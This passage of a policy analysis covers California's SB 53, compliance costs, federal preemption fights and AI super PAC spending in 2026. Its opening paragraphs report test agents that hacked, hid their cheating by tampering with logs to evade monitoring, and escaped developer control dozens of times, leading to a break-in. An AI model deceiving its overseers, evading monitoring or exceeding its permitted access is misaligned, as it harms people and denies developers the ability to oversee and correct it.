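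That second explanation is too broad. The exclusion appears in only one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident, the one about models that deceive their developer to evade its monitoring. It covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and some of the agents hid their cheating from the company by interfering with logs. If the models were above the compute threshold, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report the deception. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

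California eventually acted on a different legal basis. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

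If a court orders OpenAI to change how it trains and tests models, general laws that long predate frontier AI may slow the company more than SB 53 has. The suit supports a16z's argument that existing law applies to AI developers. But it came four months after the break-in, which a rule on testing conditions might have prevented.

Officials have since moved towards stricter rules. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the governor published recommendations for mandatory standards and oversight. If these become law, the effects of SB 53 will be a poor guide to the effects of the rules that replace it.

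### What compliance costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used language models to estimate that complying with the 2025 version of the RAISE Act would take roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the upper figure would cost $840,000, or 0.17 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. The method is crude because no company had yet complied with the act, so the models had no data on actual compliance costs. The estimate also predates the act's amendments. Still, it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for paperwork to seriously burden a company of that size.

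A law's total cost depends heavily on how many companies it covers. In 2019, economists working for the California Department of Justice estimated that initial compliance with the state's new privacy law might cost businesses up to $55 billion. They assumed that a firm with more than 500 employees would spend about $2 million, and that the law would reach hundreds of thousands of smaller firms. SB 53's stricter duties probably apply to fewer than ten companies. If each spent $2 million, the total would be under $20 million.

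Much of that spending would have happened without the law. The legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, and CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. This is a good reason to expect little slowdown from SB 53, and a reason to expect only a modest gain in safety.

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than compliance paperwork. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a one-week delay would cost about $230 million in revenue, more than 250 times the upper estimate for a year of compliance work. SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model, so the law imposes no waiting period. It delays a release only if the developer's own plan calls for tests that the developer would otherwise have skipped or shortened.

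The best evidence that demanding safeguards can slow AI development comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company strengthened the security of its testing and training and paused some internal work on its Astra model. It said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But SB 53 did not require these controls, and OpenAI might have avoided some of the delay by installing them earlier instead of hurrying to do so after the break-in.

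In the same statement, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during development. OpenAI had an interest in stressing its own costs, since it wanted to show regulators that it was taking the accident seriously and a new law would impose similar costs on rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might protect OpenAI from competitors and might also be necessary for safety. Most startups would be exempt from the new duties under the present revenue test.

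### Investment and new companies in California

When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups in 2024. In 2025 their share was about 60 percent, or $122 billion of $202 billion, according to the data company Crunchbase. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and most of 2025 had passed before Newsom signed the law.

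The first quarter of 2026 was the first with SB 53 in force. In that quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless car company Waymo, all then based in California, together raised about $188 billion, well over half of the venture capital invested worldwide. Technical progress did not visibly slow either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding during the law's first year.

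These figures rule out a collapse, but they do not show that the law was harmless. Suppose investment in Californian AI companies grew from $100 billion to $160 billion in a year, but would have reached $170 billion without the law. The law would then have cost the state $10 billion of investment in a year of 60 percent growth. A loss of that size could go unnoticed during such a boom, because nobody can observe the $170 billion.

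Timing is another problem because investors react when they expect a law, as well as when it takes effect. Some may have held back in mid-2024, when SB 1047 looked likely to pass, and returned after the veto. If so, a comparison of investment before and after January 2026 would make that recovery look like growth despite regulation.

Investment totals also show little about new companies, because four huge deals can outweigh thousands of small ones. A count of new AI companies in each state would be better evidence on the investors' main worry. But SB 53 imposes duties on almost no new companies, so a fall in the number of Californian startups would more likely have another cause, such as rents or the difficulty of competing with OpenAI. The law could still be responsible if founders or their investors were already worried about the duties they would face after succeeding.

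Counts of leading companies can also mislead. Just after Newsom signed SB 53, Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's blog, wrote that California had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, the same number as in his veto message a year earlier. The second figure may just repeat the first, so the match is weak evidence that the number held steady. In February 2026, Musk's Texas-based company SpaceX bought xAI. A simple tally might record this as a frontier developer leaving California a month after the state's safety law took effect, but Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 and was combining two companies he already controlled.

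### Products withheld from Europe

Opponents of safety bills often point to Europe, where American companies have delayed or withheld some AI products. The table lists the best-known cases and the reasons companies or regulators gave.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Google postponed the launch in June 2023 and went ahead in July | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
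| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a text version in March 2025 | The Irish privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta withheld them from July 2024 | The "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", mainly privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple held it back from June 2024 until spring 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
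| OpenAI's Sora video generator | It missed the December 2024 launch and arrived in February 2025 | OpenAI did not name a specific rule |

None of these reasons concerned catastrophic risk. The EU's safety duties for general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2025, after all five decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5 in both Europe and the United States five days later. GPT-5 is only one model, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking those duties until August 2026. Still, its release in Europe is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety duties alone drive frontier models out of a market.

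A company's explanation also needs checking, since the company may be blaming a law it wants to change. Apple was fighting the Commission over the competition rules when it announced its delay. One check is whether rivals released similar products under the same law. In September 2024, the French company Mistral published an open-weight model that could process images, two months after Meta said it would withhold its own, so European law did not prevent such releases in general. Meta's difficulty probably came from how privacy regulation applied to its particular plan to train on Europeans' posts.

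A list of public delays can also miss some of the harm, because a company might cancel a product over a safety rule and never announce it. The clearest official interruption to frontier models in 2026 was the American export control order against Anthropic, which was unrelated to SB 53.

### Studies of comparable rules

Economists have measured the effects of other regulations much more carefully. The best-known study relevant to this dispute is by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who examined venture investment around May 2018, when the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Europe with the change in the United States over the same months to remove any trend that affected both equally. In their 2018 working paper, they estimated that the number of European technology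 deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent.

Those are large effects, but the study covered only the first few months, when investors were most uncertain about enforcement. The comparison may also exaggerate the total loss. If an investor moves a $10 million deal from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses $10 million and America gains $10 million, so the gap between them widens by $20 million even though total investment has not changed. A Californian legislator might still care about investment leaving the state, even if the total stayed the same.

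Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied the same law using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but the researchers estimated that consumers lost a good deal because some apps that would have succeeded were never made.

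Both studies support the investors' claim that regulation can hurt young companies. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, however small, while SB 53's stricter duties start at $500 million in revenue. The findings about tiny firms therefore do not carry over to SB 53's narrower rules for a few of the world's richest firms. They are more relevant to proposals without a size test, such as standards that every AI company must follow.

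French labour law, like SB 53, places extra obligations on companies above a certain size. Many of them begin at 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that firms just below that line were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have pushed them over it. They estimated that the rules acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profit and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 percent.

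A company with $480 million in revenue might likewise hesitate to cross SB 53's revenue threshold. But French firms near their threshold were often growing slowly and could choose to stay at 49 employees for years. A successful AI company may grow from $400 million to $2 billion in revenue in a year, and would be foolish to turn away customers to avoid a safety plan that costs less than $1 million. The French result matters more if legislators attach expensive duties to the threshold.

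Ariel Stern's 2017 study of medical devices may be the most relevant to SB 1047. Stern found that American regulators took about seven months, or 34 percent, longer to approve the first device of a new kind than the next one. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval became considerably faster once regulators published clear guidelines for testing that kind of device. SB 1047 did not require approval, but it banned unreasonably risky releases at a time when no standard tests existed, so the most innovative developers might have faced the longest delays. Stern's findings support a16z's complaint about uncertainty better than anything the firm cited, and they suggest that legislators should publish test standards before enforcing such a ban.

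### A comparison that could settle the question

Researchers would usually measure whether SB 53 has slowed AI development by comparing regulated developers with similar unregulated ones, but almost no similar developers are unregulated. Nearly all the large American developers are in California or do most of their business there, and they release each model across the whole country at once. Comparing states will also get harder, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws and *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes bipartisan interest in further rules.

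Researchers could look for the pattern that Aghion and colleagues found in France. If many developers trained models with just under 10^26 FLOP after 2025, they might be avoiding SB 53. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that line, but avoidance is an unlikely explanation because the company has asked legislators to lower the threshold. The exact compute of each model would show whether models cluster just below the line or are spread well beneath it.

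Europe offers a better natural experiment, because the same company often sells the same model there and in the United States. Researchers could record the number of days between each model's American and European releases, before and after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. They could then compare models above the EU's compute threshold with smaller ones, which face the same privacy and competition laws but not the extra safety duties. If the average gap grew from 5 to 35 days for the large models and from 5 to 15 days for the small ones, the safety duties would account for about 20 of the large models' 30 extra days.

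Even that comparison would miss a developer that delayed its release everywhere to satisfy Europe. To detect this, researchers would need company records showing when training and safety tests ended, when the product was otherwise ready, and the reason for any delay. SB 53 does not collect this information. The first state reports under the law are due by January 2027 and will cover incidents, whistleblower complaints and the law's definitions, but they need not include costs or delays. California could add a short confidential questionnaire for the few companies concerned, at very little expense to them.

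With so few developers, the answers would be detailed case histories, not a precise statistical estimate. They would still show whether a typical safety duty takes an afternoon or three months, which neither the investors nor Wiener could say in 2024. They could also show what the developer found during the delay. A three-week delay is lost time if testers find nothing, but it may be well worth it if they find that agents can escape the test environment.

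## State laws, federal preemption and election spending

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its opponents argued less about the contents of state AI bills and more about whether states should pass them at all. a16z and its allies asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. From August 2025 they also raised money to elect candidates who agreed with them.

### Fifty sets of rules

The complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws extends the fixed-cost argument, because each different law adds its own compliance costs. If studying and following one state's AI law cost a company a hypothetical $40,000 a year, twenty different laws would cost it $800,000. That could pay for several engineers at a startup but would hardly matter to Google. In a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Association of Manufacturers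 warned that a "fifty-state patchwork" could stifle innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the matter one of national security and wrote that a single standard would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", StateScoop reported.

The burden on small firms depends on which laws they have to follow. California's and New York's frontier laws exempt small firms from their strictest requirements, and the two laws are now very similar. Neither requires anything the other prohibits, so a developer covered by both can write one safety plan and meet whichever reporting deadline is shorter.

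Small firms are more likely to run into state laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and chatbots. Andrew Ng and other critics of SB 1047 preferred such laws to rules on models. If Congress preempted all state laws on frontier models but no others, a startup selling hiring software would have as many rules to follow as before. The patchwork argument therefore supports preempting laws on uses more than it supports preempting laws like SB 53.

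### The interstate-commerce argument

In its August 2024 letter to Wiener, a16z had also objected that SB 1047 could interfere with interstate commerce. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not burden such trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts applying this doctrine nearly always strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. If a law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, they strike it down only when its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. SB 1047 treated a laboratory in Texas no worse than one in San Francisco, so a16z would have had to show that the bill's burden was clearly excessive.

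The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws over their effects in other states in 2023, in a case about California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, and producers said they would have to rebuild barns across the country. The justices unanimously rejected the theory that a state law is invalid just because most of its practical effects fall elsewhere. A majority also dismissed the producers' case.

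AI developers might have a better case against Californian rules than pork producers. A farmer can, at some expense, keep separate barns for the Californian market, but an AI developer usually trains one model for everybody. Californian rules on training would in practice apply nationwide, although people in the other 49 states had no vote on them. This objection was much stronger against SB 1047, which could have stopped a release, than against SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information.

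The argument also fits poorly with a16z's other legal point, that SB 1047 might not apply to work done outside California. If the law applied only to work inside the state, it would put little burden on companies elsewhere. If it also covered work done elsewhere, companies would have no reason to leave California to avoid it. Lawyers do often argue incompatible positions in case a court rejects one.

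### Preemption without a federal standard

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to comply with the Senate's Byrd rule. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill by a simple majority, but the rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget.

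Cruz's supporters described the money at stake as a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the wording still held $42 billion of existing broadband funding "hostage", according to the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025).

Several Republicans objected too. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that Josh Hawley promised to get the ban removed, Rand Paul said he would support an amendment to remove it, and John Cornyn worried about its effect on Texas's new AI law. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee gave the main argument against preempting state laws without a federal replacement, saying that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

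Even some supporters of the ban wanted a federal law to follow it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute considered the budget bill a realistic route to preemption, though not the best one, and hoped Congress would then write a national framework, according to the institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. But companies that already had preemption would have had much less reason to help Congress write new rules.

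The House text of the ban exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, such as those on negligence and fraud, so critics exaggerated slightly if they said it would leave no law at all. California sued OpenAI under laws of this kind in November 2026. But general laws don't require a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident, so a state that accepted the ban would have gone without the specific duties that SB 53 later created.

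On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote understates support for preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn had collapsed. Cruz soon promised to revive the ban, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped it in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

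President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on interstate-commerce grounds. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

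### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which combined preemption with federal duties for frontier developers. Frontier AI governance was the first part of a much broader bill. The draft would displace state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that these could include all three state laws on frontier developers. One of the three was from Illinois, whose legislature had passed its bill only weeks before, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

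Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, thought it was the best federal proposal so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted "narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal authorities".

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would preempt new state requirements for transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed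 an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal penalties for willful violations.

If Congress paired preemption with real duties, investors who wanted one national rulebook would get one containing duties they had fought in California. a16z's policy staff had objected to mandatory audits three months earlier. Once Congress offers such a trade, the two sides are again arguing about what the rules should contain.

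| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties for developers | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | None | Senate removed the ban, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, 2025 | Would have blocked enforcement | None | Republicans dropped the proposal |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure through funding | None | State laws stayed on the books |
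| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year preemption of laws on model development | Rules for frontier developers | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, audits, outside evaluators | Introduced but not passed |

News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December. Any not passed by 3 January will lapse.

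Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Trahan plans to propose independent testing of leading models and clearer liability for their developers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, wants to chair the House science committee and has promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

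Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, much as Republicans tried to do with preemption. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article, predicted that the patchwork of state laws would survive the election but that a federal standard might follow.

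### Licensing by export control

While Congress debated, the Trump administration gained considerable control over the release of new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Trump stated in the order that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

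In an October analysis in Lawfare, Conner called the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

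Investors and open-source groups responded mainly by defending open models. Their July appeals to the administration did not focus on early government access to closed models. a16z could not easily object to all federal testing, because its own roadmap would let a federal office test models for national security risks.

The June episode supports one of the investors' older warnings that officials who control releases will favour companies able to negotiate with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have large staffs in Washington, while a startup may not know whom to contact. But the threat came from the federal government under existing export law, so preempting every state AI law would not have prevented it.

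LawAI concluded that Congress should deal with the security risks of advanced models through a transparent law. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary would need a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk to suspend a model for 45 days, and a written finding for a 90-day order. A developer would at least know the grounds for the suspension and when it would end.

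### Who paid for the election campaigns

Both sides of the fight over state laws also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. They worked mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the largest network, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It said it had amassed $100 million, according to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Other early backers included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, Gage found. The network supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

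Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. The two networks shared a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. On the day Moore's article appeared, Meta announced a separate super PAC for California and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who favoured lighter regulation.

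A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. That condition may limit election spending less than it seems to. If a nonprofit had already set aside $10 million from other donors for policy work, a company's gift could pay for that work and free the $10 million for campaigns.

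Two more groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they associated with the AI industry. AI workers and teachers' and professors' unions funded Guardrails Alliance. Gage calls these groups populists because they object mainly to the power of AI companies and less to the risk of catastrophe.

### Why the spending totals differ

News reports put the cost of these campaigns anywhere from about $50 million to over $500 million, mostly because they counted different things. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170.5 million from cryptocurrency groups. The remaining $79.5 million roughly matches the $79 million that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported for AI groups.

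| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $526.6 million | Contributions from crypto and AI companies and people associated with them | White, in *Tech Influence Watch* |
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs on federal elections | White |
| $79 million | The AI groups' share of that spending, across 68 seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' spending in another tracker, up to 6 November | Gage |
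| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count the same dollars several times. The $526.6 million, for example, includes money that donors gave to super PACs, which later spent some of it on elections. The gap between $79 million and $72.3 million probably reflects different lists of committees. The totals also depend on the date. In August the total for AI groups was only $55.5 million, out of $107 million raised, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

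Estimates of opposition to AI safety bills should exclude cryptocurrency money. a16z has funded both causes, but Fairshake chose its candidates for their positions on cryptocurrency. Its committees spent about $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had available, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

With the cryptocurrency groups excluded, the AI industry's opponents spent more than the industry did to support or oppose federal candidates. Gage counted $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. These figures leave out state races, lobbying and most work by nonprofits, including a group backed by Andreessen and Brockman that says it has $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres. The public totals therefore don't show which side spent more overall.

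### Alex Bores and the June primary

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Sledge put their combined spending for and against him at $21.3 million. Stan gives somewhat higher figures, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. The larger total may include allied committees or later filings.

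Bores lost, which was the result Leading the Future wanted, and the network spent about half as much as its opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so a voter who wanted strict AI laws could reasonably have chosen either man. The network kept someone who had written a state safety law out of Congress, but it did not get an opponent of such laws elected in his place.

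The race may have worked better as a warning to other legislators. A state legislator who usually raises $300,000 for a campaign might drop an AI bill after seeing $8 million of advertising against Bores. But Bores also attracted $15 million of support, so a legislator could equally conclude that writing a safety law brings in rich allies.

### The November results

Leading the Future was far more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in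 politics was clearly not working.

Public First did much better with Democratic candidates than with Republican ones. It supported Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was elected to Congress. The table counts the general-election candidates Gage names for the two networks and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats backed by Public First | 4 | 0 |
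| Republicans backed by Public First | 1 | 4 |
| Democrats backed by Leading the Future | 1 | 0 |
| Republicans backed by Leading the Future | 0 | 3 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network supported them. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationally, and that swing explains these results better than the candidates' views on AI do. The swing may also explain why all 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, since most of them were Republicans.

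Win rates can also mislead because a committee may choose easy races. Fairshake's spokesman advertised 86 wins in 93 races, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that cryptocurrency and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by 4 November.

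The clearest vote on AI was about data centres, with voters going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results show that the industry is unpopular, at least where it wants to build. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion about safety plans for frontier models, or about whether California or Congress should require them.

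Elections also cannot settle the factual disputes in this debate. Complying with twenty state laws would cost small firms just as much if Graham had won, and Wiener's victory is not evidence of whether SB 1047 would have delayed a release or prevented an attack. The results do affect what Congress is likely to pass, and they may make legislators less afraid of the industry's election spending.

### Is each campaign bought?

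Critics say that a few very rich investors and executives are trying to buy their way out of regulation. Public Citizen, a watchdog group, calls super PACs modeled on Fairshake "corporate supremacist." The donations clearly support part of this charge. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave $75 million to a network that aims to override state AI laws, and all four have a financial interest in companies those laws affect.

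Opponents of state laws make a similar charge about the safety movement. They point to Anthropic and to donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes preventing AI catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading defender of state AI laws, has received funding from such donors, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Anthropic could also benefit commercially from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not.

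The dates count against the simplest version of both charges, that the networks bought their allies' positions, because people held those positions before either network had any money. a16z opposed SB 1047 a year before Leading the Future existed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched and several months before Public First formed. The donors more likely chose allies who already agreed with them.

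Money can still affect which of those allies win office and how much the public hears from them. It can also influence undecided politicians. Most members of Congress have never written an AI bill, and one who has no firm view on preemption may find it easier to agree with whichever network could spend $5 million in the next primary. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it will be active in 2028.

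Nonprofits make this influence harder to trace because many of them do not have to name their donors. Stan (2026) noted in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that watchdogs have raised concerns about such "dark money" in the industry's campaign. Public First has a nonprofit arm too, although Anthropic announced its own gifts. Requiring every group that campaigns on AI policy to disclose its large donors would help voters judge both sides, without anyone first having to decide whose motives are better.
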